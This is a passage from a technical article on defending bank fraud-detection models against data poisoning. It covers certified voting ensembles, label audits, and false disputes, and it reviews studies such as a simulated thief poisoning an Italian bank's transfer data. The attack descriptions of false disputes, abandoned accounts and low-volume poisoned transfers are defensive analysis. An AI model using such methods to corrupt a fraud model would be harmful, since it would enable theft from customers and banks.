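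*η* + *a*/(2√(2*m*))

The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. If groceries make up 30% of typical purchases but 40% of one customer's, that customer is at least 10 percentage points away from typical.

With 5% of accounts corrupt, the second term is about 0.4% when each account has 20 payments and 0.04% when each has 2,000. If honest customers can differ from the typical pattern by 10 percentage points, the first term is 10%, far larger than the second term, which is the part caused by the attack. Longer histories and more accounts don't reduce the first term.

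This is a worst case, in which all honest customers may differ from the target in the same direction. A bank usually wants to learn the average behaviour of its customers, and many of their differences should cancel out. But an attacker can make every corrupt account differ in the same direction without any of them looking stranger than an honest customer.

Jain and Orlitsky extended the work on batches to classification. They proved that if there are enough batches and at most 40% are corrupt, an algorithm can clean the data while keeping nearly all the honest batches. With 5% corrupt, it would keep more than 99% of them. This removes far fewer honest accounts than deleting every account whose removal happens to improve the model. The proof assumes that honest batches are alike, although Jain and Orlitsky say the result extends to batches that differ slightly. For classification, they give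 a fast algorithm only for models that flag certain ranges of a single number, such as payments between €200 and €300, whereas a fraud model combines many features.

A bank can reduce the differences by comparing accounts only within the same segment, for example students' accounts with other students' accounts. This makes *η* smaller but may make *a* larger. Fifty corrupt accounts are 5% of 1,000, but if the attacker registers them all as small businesses and the bank has only 100 of those, half of that segment is corrupt and the guarantee no longer holds. The bank should therefore estimate the corrupt share separately for each segment.

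If the bank has a trusted set, it can compare each account with that instead. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* in training, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights that minimise

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* + *λ*√(Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*²/*m<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the discrepancy between source *i* and the trusted set, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of examples from that source. The first sum favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second term favours using as much data as possible. The setting *λ* balances the two. A very large *λ* weights sources only by size, as if the bank had pooled all the data, and a very small *λ* puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted set.

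This method doesn't require an honest majority, and it allows for differences between sources. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, it did better than training on all the data or on the trusted data alone, for every type and amount of corruption tested. But its theory covers a weaker attacker, who can change the distribution a source's examples are drawn from but can't choose each example. The method also estimates *d<sub>i</sub>* poorly for an account with only 20 payments, and gives less weight to honest customers whose habits are missing from the trusted set.

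### Giving each account one vote in training

Another approach keeps all the accounts but limits how much each can influence the model. Hoang (2024) calls this *source-based learning* in *The poison of dimensionality*. During ordinary training, every payment pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the algorithm follows the average push. In source-based learning, the algorithm first averages the pushes within each account, then combines the accounts' averages with a method that resists extreme values, such as a type of median. An account with 5,000 poisoned payments then has no more influence than one with 50. Hoang points out that security therefore depends on the share of accounts that are corrupt rather than the number of poisoned payments.

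The number of parameters also affects how much poison a model can withstand. Hoang studied linear and logistic regression with two common robust ways of combining the pushes from individual examples. For large models with plenty of honest data spread evenly in all directions, an attacker can make training settle on any model they choose once the number of parameters reaches 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned examples. With 5% poison, that is about 61,000 parameters. In a model with many parameters, each honest example pushes mostly in irrelevant directions, while the attacker can make every poisoned example push in the same direction.

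Hoang expects grouping by source to raise this limit roughly in proportion to the number of examples per source, but has not proved it. A logistic regression with a few dozen features is far below the limit, but one with a separate parameter for each of 100,000 merchants could exceed it.

Most accounts contain no fraud, so a median that ignores unusual accounts may also ignore the ones the model needs to learn to recognise fraud. Hoang adds that differences between honest users make a model easier to poison, as in the work on batches.

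### Splitting accounts among many models

Voting ensembles offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on honest customers being alike. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training examples into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Because they assign examples individually, one account's payments could end up in many parts. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, assign whole users instead. They designed the method for federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model without handing over their data, but a bank can apply the same idea to accounts it already holds:

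1. Compute a hash of each account number and use it to assign the account to one of 101 models.
2. Train each model only on the payments of its own accounts.
3. Ask all 101 models whether a new payment is fraud.
4. Follow the majority.

Each account can affect only one model. In the worst case, a corrupt account reverses that model's vote, which takes one vote from the winning side and gives it to the other. If the winner has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the loser *n*<sub>2</sub>, the number of corrupt accounts that can't change the result is

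(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>)/2, rounded down

Suppose the models vote 66 to 35 that a gift card purchase is fraud. The lead is 31, so the result is safe against 15 corrupt accounts, whatever their payments and labels contain. Fifteen reversed votes would leave it at 51 to 50, and a sixteenth would change the result. (With an even number of models, the formula also has to allow for ties.)

The guarantee also covers poison that is already in the data. If at most 15 accounts are corrupt, the models would have reached the same result without the corruption. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such guarantees cover backdoor attacks too, as long as the attack fails without poisoned training data. But the guarantee doesn't mean the result is correct. It applies equally if the models vote 66 to 35 to accept a fraudulent payment because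 they have seen too little fraud of that kind.

The guarantee holds only if each account affects only one model. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that a model changes only when its own data does. In a bank, shared features are a greater danger. If every model uses a shop's recent fraud rate as a feature, one customer's false disputes can influence all 101 models. One customer can also influence all the models if the bank sets their alert thresholds on a common set of untrusted payments.

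The figure of 15 assumes that every corrupt account goes to a different model and reverses a vote for fraud. If the hash uses a secret key, an attacker can't control which model each account goes to. With random assignment, an attacker would need about 28 accounts on average to reach 16 of the 66 models that voted for fraud, and a single account may not be enough to reverse the vote of a model trained on hundreds of others. The bank can rely on the margin above 15 only if the key stays secret.

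Sixteen verified freelancer accounts would cost $4,800 to $11,200 at the prices Group-IB found. If 5% of 100,000 accounts were corrupt, the attacker would have 5,000, enough to reach every model.

### The price of the vote

If a bank has 5,000 known frauds, each of the 101 models receives about 50 of them. If 100 of the frauds involve gift cards, each model receives about one on average, and more than a third of the models receive none. Those models may not recognise gift card fraud, so the vote on it may be close or wrong even without an attack.

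The table shows how the number of models affects the guarantee when about 65% of them vote for the winner:

| Models | Known frauds per model | Example vote | Corrupt accounts withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 455 | 7 to 4 | 1 |
| 101 | about 50 | 66 to 35 | 15 |
| 501 | about 10 | 327 to 174 | 76 |

The last row is optimistic, because models trained on 10 frauds would probably disagree more. Cao and colleagues also found that with more groups, their ensembles withstood more corrupt users but were less accurate when nobody attacked. On handwritten digits from 1,000 simulated users, an ensemble of 500 models correctly classified at least 81% of test images no matter what 100 corrupt users did.

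The guarantees are weaker for harder tasks. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test results would stay the same with more than 500 training images added or removed. On CIFAR-10 images, they could guarantee this for only nine added or removed images. Fraud detection may be closer to CIFAR-10, because known frauds are scarce and varied.

Levine and Feizi's method withstands more changes if the attacker can alter only labels, because each model can then learn from the features of all the examples and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, this raised the number of changes from nine to more than 300. A bank could use this version against false disputes, but it gives no guarantee against the gift card fraudster, whose purchases add new features to the data.

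Another way to get more from the data is to let the models' training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several models. This allows more models without giving each one less data, although each account then affects several votes. The method improved on Levine and Feizi's guarantees.

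Differences between customers don't invalidate the vote's guarantee, but they can make the lead smaller. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case with 100 simulated users, each of whom had images of only two of the ten digits. Assigning users randomly to 20 models left some models with no examples of certain digits. When each user had 50 images, the ensemble could guarantee more than 80% accuracy against at most two corrupt users. Estimating which digits each user had and spreading the five types of user evenly across the models raised that number to five.

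A bank could similarly spread business and personal accounts evenly across its models. However, Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to influence their assignment by manipulating what they submit. If a false customer type could also move other customers to different models, one account would affect several votes. The bank could instead assign accounts using a separate hash for each account type recorded at opening. Each account's model would then depend only on its own number and type, although each model would get only roughly the same number of accounts of each type.

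Training the 101 models takes roughly as long as training one model on all the data, since each trains on only about 1% of it. Scoring takes longer than with one model, because every payment has to go through all 101 before the bank approves it. A bank that can't accept the delay or the loss of accuracy could keep its main model and run the ensemble afterwards on a sample of approved payments. It would lose the guarantee for its live decisions, but investigators could start looking for poison among the payments that the main model accepted and the ensemble voted to flag.

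## Auditing labels that an attacker can influence

A vote among models limits how much one account's data can affect the result, but all of the models still learn from labels, most of which the bank doesn't set itself. A transaction usually gets a fraud label if the cardholder complains and a "legitimate" label if they don't. Someone who can influence whether a cardholder complains may mislead the model without forging any other part of the record.

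### Who can set a fraud label

| Who or what sets the label | How it happens | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Disputes a payment or answers an investigator's call | Dispute payments they really made, or confirm fraudulent ones |
| Merchant | Contests a dispute, for example with proof of delivery | Supply false proof |
| Bank investigator | Records the outcome of a case | Bribe an investigator or steal a login |
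| Automatic rule | Labels every payment that meets a condition, such as all recent payments on a blocked card | Meet the condition on purpose |
| Passage of time | Nobody disputes the payment before the deadline | Keep the amounts so small that the victim doesn't notice |

Most of these routes don't require breaking into the bank's systems. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) points out that when a system learns from its users' feedback, an attacker needs only an ordinary user account to change labels.

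Several of these parties can affect the label on a single payment. The label may start as "legitimate" by default, become "fraud" when the cardholder disputes the payment, and return to "legitimate" when the merchant proves delivery. The signed entries for label changes described earlier would show who was responsible for an error, but the bank should also record the reason for each change, because customers dispute payments for reasons other than fraud, such as a parcel that never arrived or a subscription they forgot about. If the bank marks all of these disputes as fraud, honest customers add false fraud labels without meaning to.

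### Hidden fraud and false fraud reports

An attacker can leave fraud labeled "legitimate" or get honest payments labeled "fraud". Hidden fraud lowers the scores of similar payments, so the next model misses more fraud. False fraud reports raise the scores of similar honest payments and cause more false alarms.

False fraud reports have more effect per label than undisputed purchases, because fraud labels are so rare. Suppose the training data contains 500 purchases from one shop, 10 of them labeled fraud. A model with no other information would estimate a 2% risk of fraud at this shop. A fraudster would have to add 500 undisputed purchases to halve that estimate, while customers who have already bought from the shop could double it by disputing only 10 honest purchases.

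False reports can also make the model miss fraud. If investigators can check only a fixed number of alerts a day, and false reports push 100 honest purchases onto the list, then 100 other payments, some of them possibly fraudulent, drop off it.

However, the damage from false reports is easier to undo. When the model flags an honest purchase, an investigator calls the cardholder, who confirms it, and the next training set gains a correct label. A fraudulent purchase with a low score doesn't prompt a call, so its false label is more likely to last.

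### False disputes and abandoned accounts

A customer who disputes a genuine purchase usually wants the money back and may never have thought about the bank's model, but the dispute can still affect it. The purchase came from the customer's own phone, went to their home address and fitted their habits, so labeling it as fraud trains the model not to treat these as signs of a legitimate purchase. Such disputes mostly add noise when they are scattered across many shops, but if they concentrate on one shop, the model can learn to score all of that shop's customers as riskier.

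Abandoned accounts make fraudsters' details look safe. Fraudsters sometimes create these accounts to mislead the model, but Tittelfitz notes that they also try many combinations of details to find one that gets past the current model, and the failed attempts leave unused accounts behind.

Suppose a fraudster opens 200 accounts with similar details, commits fraud with 20 and never uses the rest. If the bank labels the unused accounts "legitimate", the fraud rate for those details in the training data is only 10%. If the bank leaves unused accounts out, the rate is 100%, but the model no longer learns from honest people who sign up and never use their account.

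A model that scores sign-ups has only one training example per account, so grouping examples by account doesn't help. The bank has to look for links between accounts instead, such as sign-ups from the same block of IP addresses.

### Mass false reporting in practice

The best-documented cases come from email. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where users could mark messages as "not spam". Spammers used large numbers of stolen accounts to cast these votes for their own messages. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same addresses for longer.

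The researchers looked for clusters of accounts and found 1.1 million that were probably compromised. Their reported false positive rate of 0.17% is low, but at that rate a bank with a million honest accounts would wrongly flag 1,700 of them.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counts at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 that tried to shift Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein also describes false reports against innocent targets. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app, and someone posted on a criminal forum about how to use Google's reporting systems against a competitor.

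There is much less public evidence for payments. None of the real poisoning cases on NIST's list involves payments, and Tittelfitz mentions deliberately abandoned accounts without saying how common they are. The email cases show that criminals will corrupt labels on a large scale when it is profitable, but they can't show how often this happens at banks. A spammer who already has an account can vote "not spam" for free, whereas a false dispute requires a purchase, starts an investigation and may get the account closed.

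### How much damage false labels do

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to detect fraud in one million insurance claims. They then flipped 5% of the labels at random and retrained it.

| Measure | Original labels | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
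| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |

The figures in the last column contradict one another. With the recall and false positive rate given there, an accuracy of 74.5% requires about 45% of the claims to be fraudulent, while a precision of 38% requires about 3.5%. Yet Zeng and colleagues, in their survey of financial AI, cite the fall in recall as evidence that even random label flips can severely impair a fraud model.

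It is also unclear which labels Kure and colleagues flipped. One passage refers to 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, another to 5% of fraud labels. If 3.5% of the million claims are fraudulent, flipping only fraud labels would hide 1,750 of 35,000 frauds, which could hardly halve recall. Flipping both kinds would also mark 48,250 honest claims as fraud, so 59% of the claims labelled as fraud would be honest.

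The test data may have contained false labels too, because the workflow in the paper adds the poison before splitting the claims into training and test sets. If so, even a perfect model would appear to catch only 41% of frauds. The experiment therefore gives little idea of what 5% poison would do to a bank.

False disputes could not easily reach 5% of all labels. A bank with 5 million payments and a dispute rate of 0.2% receives 10,000 disputes. To flip 5% of the labels, an attacker would need 250,000 false disputes, 25 times the usual total, and the bank would notice.

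A realistic attacker can change far fewer labels but can choose them well. Xiao and colleagues studied how an attacker might choose which labels to flip against support vector machines. One of their methods searches for false labels that the original model fits badly but a retrained model can fit well, so that retraining moves the boundary between the classes as far as possible. These flips did more harm than random ones. The attacker in these experiments knew all the training data and could flip any label equally easily, whereas a cardholder can dispute only their own payments.

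Zeng and colleagues describe a similar result from price forecasting. An attacker swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the 10% of examples that had been least profitable in simulated trading, and losses rose by more than 130%.

### Comparing a label with similar payments

One way to audit labels is to compare each payment with its *nearest neighbours*, the *k* payments whose features are most similar. The check calculates

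*d* = neighbours with a different label / *k*

When the classes are about equally common, a *d* above 0.5 is suspicious. In payment data, this rule would flag almost every real fraud as suspicious, because most payments of any kind are legitimate. Suppose 0.2% of all payments are labeled fraud, and a disputed payment with that label has 20 neighbours, 4 of which share it. Then *d* is 0.8. But the fraud rate among the neighbours is 20%, a hundred times the normal rate, which supports the dispute.

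A bank should therefore compare the fraud rate among a payment's nearest neighbours with the overall rate, and it needs far more than 20 neighbours to do so. An ordinary payment has no frauds among its 20 nearest neighbours about 96% of the time, and a real fraud of a new kind may also have none. Among 1,000 neighbours, an ordinary payment has about 2 frauds, while one that resembles a known type of fraud might have 30.

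*Confident learning* compares labels with a model's scores. The bank scores each payment with a model that did not train on it and calculates the average score of payments labeled fraud. A payment labeled legitimate that scores above this average is probably a hidden fraud. If reported frauds score 0.62 on average, an undisputed payment that scores 0.80 is worth checking. To look for false disputes, the bank can pick out disputed payments that score below the average for payments labeled legitimate.

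Tittelfitz tested whether such corrections make the measured false positive rate more accurate. One dataset contained account sign-ups at Amazon Web Services, where some frauds were discovered too late to be labeled. The other was a public set of online card payments in which Tittelfitz changed 30% of the fraud labels to "legitimate". In the cases below, the actual false positive rate was 1%.

| How the labels were corrected | Measured rate, sign-ups | Measured rate, card payments |
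|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Confident learning | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Vote of several small models | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| By the model under test | 0.0% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the model takes the examples labeled legitimate that it scores highest and relabels them as fraud until the share of examples labeled fraud matches the known fraud rate. This removes most of its false positives from the count, including examples that really are legitimate. Tittelfitz proved that, among corrections that match the known fraud rate and make the same number of errors, this one underestimates the false positive rate the most.

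The small models in the third row each train on a separate slice of the data and vote on which labels are wrong. Tittelfitz assigned examples to slices at random. A bank worried about poisoning could instead keep all of an account's examples in one slice, as in the voting ensembles described earlier.

These tests involved labels that were late or missing at random, which are easier to find than labels an attacker has chosen well. If the gift card fraudster has trained the model to treat gift card purchases as safe, hidden gift card frauds get low scores, so confident learning doesn't flag their labels.

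### Features that never saw the labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured how much this problem matters by running the same checks on different sets of features. It used CIFAR-10 images and an attack that changes only labels. The attacker flips 3% of the 50,000 training labels, which makes the model mistake one class for another, such as dogs for cats, whenever an image contains a faint wave pattern.

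Each check's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the attack on dogs and cats, the nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of these labels.

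The reason is that training pulls examples with the same label together. A network that has learned to label certain dogs "cat" places them among the cats, so the false label matches those of their neighbours. To rule out poor features as the cause, Dey and Islam trained the same kind of network on the correct labels, and the check then scored 0.995. A bank couldn't use this version because it would already need the correct labels.

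They then deleted the 2,728 images that each check ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model. All the checks in this table used the DINOv2 features.

| Check | Detection score | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Comparison with the average of each class | 0.951 | 23.0% |

The check with the lowest detection score produced the safest model. The detection score reflects the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of images that nobody would consider deleting, but only the top 5% affects the retrained model. A bank testing label checks should therefore plant false labels in a copy of its data, retrain after each check and measure how much fraud the new model catches.

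The best check in the table was also easy to evade. When the attacker knew about the comparison with class averages and chose flips to evade it, the check found only 1.4% of them. The nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. But finding more flips did not always help. In a related test, one check caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but the retrained models were about equally vulnerable.

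For a bank, the equivalent of the DINOv2 features would be a description of each payment that uses no fraud labels, such as the amount, the time, the type of shop and the difference from the customer's usual spending. The bank could also train a network to predict a customer's next payment from earlier ones, which needs no fraud labels either, and use the network's internal features. It should leave out the current model's score, the shop's past fraud rate, the number of earlier disputes on the card and any blocklist built from confirmed fraud, since false labels may have influenced all of these.

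The method is weaker for payments for two reasons. First, DINOv2 learned from images that the attacker had not supplied, whereas a bank's network would learn from the bank's own payments, including the attacker's. Training the network on payments from before the suspicious accounts opened would reduce this risk. Second, a dog rarely looks exactly like a cat, but a thief and an honest customer can buy the same gift card at the same hour for the same amount. No description of the payment will then show which label is right, so investigators can use a label check only to decide which payments to examine.

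### Grouping labels by their source

A bank can also check sources of labels instead of single labels. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, developed a method for data in which each example has one label from one known source:

1. Train a separate model for each source, using that source's labels and the unlabeled examples of all the others.
2. Use each model to predict how its source would have labeled every example.
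3. Combine the predictions into one label per example, giving less weight to unreliable sources.
4. Train the final model on the combined labels with a method that tolerates remaining errors.

In one test on handwritten digits, nine honest sources supplied 1,000 labels each, and an attacker supplied up to 49,000 false ones. Methods that pooled all the labels failed as the attacker's share grew, but this method kept working because it treated the attacker as one source among ten. In another test, every source supplied the same number of labels, and the researchers increased the number of dishonest sources. The method tolerated more dishonest sources than the other methods, but it also failed when there were too many.

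A bank can't apply the method directly to all its label sources. The passage of time produces only "legitimate" labels, and a dispute form produces mainly fraud labels, so a model of either source would have little to learn. The group removal test has a similar problem, because removing every label set by the passage of time would delete almost all the legitimate payments.

Comparing investigators is more practical, because each of them uses both labels. Suppose a team of 50 marks 60% of alerts as legitimate on average, but one investigator marks 340 of 500 as legitimate. The expected count is 300, with a standard deviation of about 11, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a count this high for anyone on the team. The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns alerts at random, since an investigator who handles mostly small purchases may have good reason to clear more of them. To check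 whether the investigator's decisions were justified, the bank can have a colleague review a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision.

For disputes, the bank should group labels by account as well as by source. This separates a customer's disputed payments from the rest, but a group of three or four payments is too small for the group removal test, so counting the disputes is more useful.

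### How many disputes are suspicious

Suppose customers dispute 0.2% of all purchases, and one customer has disputed 3 out of 40. If each purchase had the same independent chance of a dispute, the probability of 3 or more disputes would be

1 − 0.998<sup>40</sup> − 40 × 0.002 × 0.998<sup>39</sup> − 780 × 0.002² × 0.998<sup>38</sup> ≈ 0.000075

or about 7.5 in 100,000. (The number 780 is the number of ways to choose 2 purchases out of 40.) That looks like strong evidence against the customer. But if the bank has a million accounts with 40 purchases each, about 75 of them will reach three disputes by luck alone.

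The true number will be much higher, because real disputes cluster. A thief often uses a stolen card number several times, so one theft produces several disputes. When an airline or concert organiser goes bankrupt, a customer may dispute every ticket they bought. Some people also dispute more charges because they check their statements more carefully or shop more often at unreliable websites. The table shows the effect of clustering when the overall dispute rate stays at 0.2%.

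| Assumption about honest customers | Accounts with 3 or more disputes, per million |
|---|---|
| Every purchase has the same independent chance | about 75 |
| 1% of customers dispute 2% of their purchases, and the rest dispute fewer than average | about 510 |
| A tenth of all disputes come in bursts of four | about 2,050 |

If 50 dishonest customers have also made three false disputes each, they make up 40% of the suspicious accounts in the first case but only 2.4% in the last. Deleting the fraud labels from all suspicious accounts in the last case would remove 150 false reports and at least 8,000 honest ones. The honest reports would come largely from stolen cards, which are the most important examples for training the model.

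A fixed limit of three also treats frequent shoppers unfairly. Even with no clustering, about 5% of honest customers who make 400 purchases would reach it. The bank should set the limit according to the number of purchases, using its own records of past disputes rather than the formula.

The bank can reduce the effect of clustering by counting incidents instead of payments. Six disputes that follow one reported card theft count as one incident, and so do claims against the same bankrupt airline. A dishonest customer could attribute all their false disputes to one reported theft, but the bank would normally replace the card after each report, so they couldn't do this often without being noticed.

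Investigators can then review the remaining accounts. Signs of a false dispute include delivery to the customer's home, approval on the customer's usual phone and later purchases from the same shop. None of these is proof, since a relative or a thief may have used the phone.

### Limiting the effect of false labels

A bank can protect its model without deciding who is lying. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If the bank trains on at most two disputes per account, an attacker needs at least 500 accounts to add 1,000 false fraud labels. The limit would also exclude some real reports, but these may add little, because a thief's fifth purchase on one card often resembles the first four. The limit should apply only to training, so that customers can still report every fraud and get their money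 back.

Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it. Attackers have added fake approval to innocent people's content to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. Similarly, a burst of disputes against one shop may come from a competitor, but the fact that rivals benefit doesn't prove that they arranged it.

Another option is to train the model to tolerate false labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes a way to do this for support vector machines. In each round of training, the method finds the examples that most strongly determine the boundary between the classes, flips the labels of a few of them at random and adjusts the model to the altered data. Over many rounds, the model depends less on any single label. In tests that included film reviews,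 it stayed more accurate than models trained with other methods as the number of false labels grew.

The method may make a fraud model slower to respond to a new type of fraud. Frauds are so rare in the data that many of the examples that determine the boundary are likely to be frauds, and the model learns to rely less on those examples. The method also does not produce a list of suspicious labels, so the bank would still need an audit to find out which customers or investigators to question.

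## Finding poison in accounts the attacker only partly controls

A thief who takes over a customer's account adds poisoned payments to an honest history. The customer keeps paying rent and buying groceries, and the bank records both people's payments under one account number, so the group removal test can measure only the combined effect of the honest and poisoned payments. The experiments on simulated devices did not include this case.

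### How honest payments hide poisoned ones

Suppose a customer has made 200 genuine payments, and a thief adds 4 fraudulent transfers that the model accepts and nobody disputes. Removing the account from the training data deletes the 4 transfers, but also 200 good examples of normal spending. Losing the transfers might help the model catch 3 more of the bank's 400 trusted frauds, while losing the genuine payments might make it miss 4 that it used to catch. The test would show a net loss of one fraud, so the bank would keep the account.

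Even if the genuine payments made no difference on average, their chance effects could hide the poison. By the square-root rule used earlier for payments that push the model in random directions, 204 of them shift it about 14 times as far as one, while four poisoned payments that all push the same way shift it only 4 times as far. In general, if *p* of a group's *n* payments are poisoned, the effect of the poison relative to the chance effect of a group that size is about

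*p* / √*n*

| Group | Poisoned payments | Honest payments | *p* / √*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole account | 4 | 200 | 0.3 |
| One month of the account | 4 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Payments from the thief's device | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Payments from 30 victims to the thief's own account | 120 | 0 | 11.0 |

Only the last group would stand out clearly. If chance effects follow a bell curve, about 2% of honest groups reach a ratio of 2, which would mean thousands of false alarms at a large bank. Customers' habits make chance effects larger. Four payments may also be too few to move any trusted fraud across the alert threshold, no matter how clean the group is.

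A long payment history helps the bank against a wholly dishonest account, but it makes poison harder to find in a stolen one. With 2,000 genuine payments instead of 200, the ratio falls to 0.09.

### Poisoning tested on bank transfers

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested this kind of attack on records from an Italian bank. They believe theirs is the first work on poisoning in fraud detection. Their main data set contains 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers are real, but most of the frauds, which make up about 1% of the total, are synthetic because the researchers had only a little over 600 real ones.

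They attacked six detectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and an active-learning system. XGBoost builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The active-learning system combines the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal payments and flags any it reproduces badly as suspicious.

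In each simulation, a thief has access to the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers for two months, and the bank retrains its model every one or two weeks. The thief chooses the amount, time and number of the transfers and imitates the victim's usual spending, but does not control the labels. If the model flags a transfer, the bank protects that customer from then on. If the model accepts it, the bank stores it as a legitimate payment and trains the next model on it, and the thief then tries to take more.

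Some of the simulated thieves knew nothing about the bank's model, some knew its features and retraining schedule, and some knew everything. Thieves without full knowledge first tested their transfers on their own model, trained on older data from the same bank. The table shows what these thieves stole when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each range covers three attack strategies and both levels of limited knowledge.

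| Detector | Average total stolen from 30 victims | Victims eventually protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €41,995 to €105,473 | 84% to 91% |
| Active learning | €46,622 to €62,549 | 83% to 90% |
| XGBoost | €117,235 to €264,530 | 62% to 77% |
| Support vector machine | €187,034 to €349,876 | 57% to 67% |
| Logistic regression | €188,065 to €388,342 | 53% to 70% |
| Neural network | €217,882 to €310,000 | 54% to 80% |

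Protection often came too late to prevent large losses. Thieves with full knowledge were never caught and stole up to €1,029,231, though Paladini and colleagues consider such knowledge hardly achievable in practice. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference overall.

The simulation favours the thief in one important way, because the bank protects a victim only when the model flags a transfer. If the thief steals €388,342 in total, the average victim loses almost €13,000 in two months. Some real customers would notice, and their reports would stop the thefts and correct the labels. The simulation also favours the bank, because the detectors wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, more than most banks could investigate. A bank that raised its alert threshold to reduce these false alarms would miss more of the thief's transfers.

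### How little poison the attack used

The published poisoning rates are listed as 114.89% to 239.55% on a scale of 10<sup>−4</sup>, which means about 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers. That is roughly 55 to 114 accepted frauds, or two to four per victim.

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can influence a production model, and these figures only partly address that doubt. They show that a thief can steal large sums with very few accepted transfers, but not how much of the theft depended on poisoning. In the limited-knowledge simulations, thefts grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. Retraining may have made the model more likely to accept fraudulent transfers. But all six detectors also used history features, such as the total sent in the previous seven days, so after several large transfers even an unchanged model would rate another one as less unusual.

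Separating these effects would have required a comparison in which the bank kept the accepted frauds out of its training data. Paladini and colleagues didn't run one, so Lunghi and colleagues could still be right about the model itself.

If the bank deletes four suspicious transfers from the training data but leaves their amounts in the features of the customer's later payments, the group removal test measures only part of the transfers' effect. The bank should recalculate those features before it trains the comparison model.

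### Why overall accuracy misses the attack

In the logistic regression case with the largest thefts, the model accepted about 114 of the thief's transfers. The two months of the attack contained about 170,000 transfers, including about 2,200 ordinary frauds, a figure inferred from the published precision and recall. The table shows how the attack would affect the bank's measurements if the model handled all other transfers as before.

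| Measure | Before the attack | During the attack, with true labels | During the attack, with the bank's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | – | about −0.07 percentage points | almost none |
| Recall, all frauds | 90.5% | about 86% | about 91% |
| Recall, the thief's transfers | – | 18% | 100% |

In the last column, a theft counts as fraud only if the model caught it. Even an auditor with the true labels would see almost no change in accuracy, and would have to look at the 30 victims separately to see how badly the model protected them.

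These false labels also interfere with the version of the group removal test that needs no trusted set. When the bank tests one victim's account, the thefts from the other 29 victims remain in the evaluation data, labeled "legitimate". The poison in each account therefore makes the poison in the others harder to detect.

### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also built a defence. Instead of looking for poison, it teaches the model to recognise transfers like the thief's before the first one arrives. At each retraining, the bank does the following:

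1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Pick genuine transfers at random and turn them into simulated frauds. Keep the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and change details such as the payee, IP address, network and session.
3. Recalculate the history features and score the simulated frauds with the model.
4. Keep those that the model wrongly accepts, label them "fraud" and put them in the training data in place of the original transfers.
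5. Train the final model on this data.

The next table shows the results against thieves with limited knowledge, again with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Average total stolen with the defence | Change in thefts |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €0 to €3,270 | −98% to −100% |
| Random forest | €0 to €30,054 | −72% to −100% |
| Support vector machine | €1,024 to €96,294 | −68% to −99.5% |
| Logistic regression | €28,696 to €123,942 | −48% to −88% |
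| Neural network | €21,607 to €164,229 | −45% to −92% |
| Active learning | €17,725 to €61,491 | −71% to +32% |

The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 32% to 96%, excluding cases where the defence stopped the attack completely. The detailed results don't match that range. They show thefts falling by at least 45% for the five detectors other than active learning, and they list 31.89% as an increase for active learning.

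With weekly retraining, thefts from the active-learning system rose by as much as 39%. This system was already among the hardest to rob, so retraining had less room to help. Chance may also explain part of the increase, because each figure is the average of only three simulations with random victims. Still, a bank with a similar system can't assume that weekly retraining will help.

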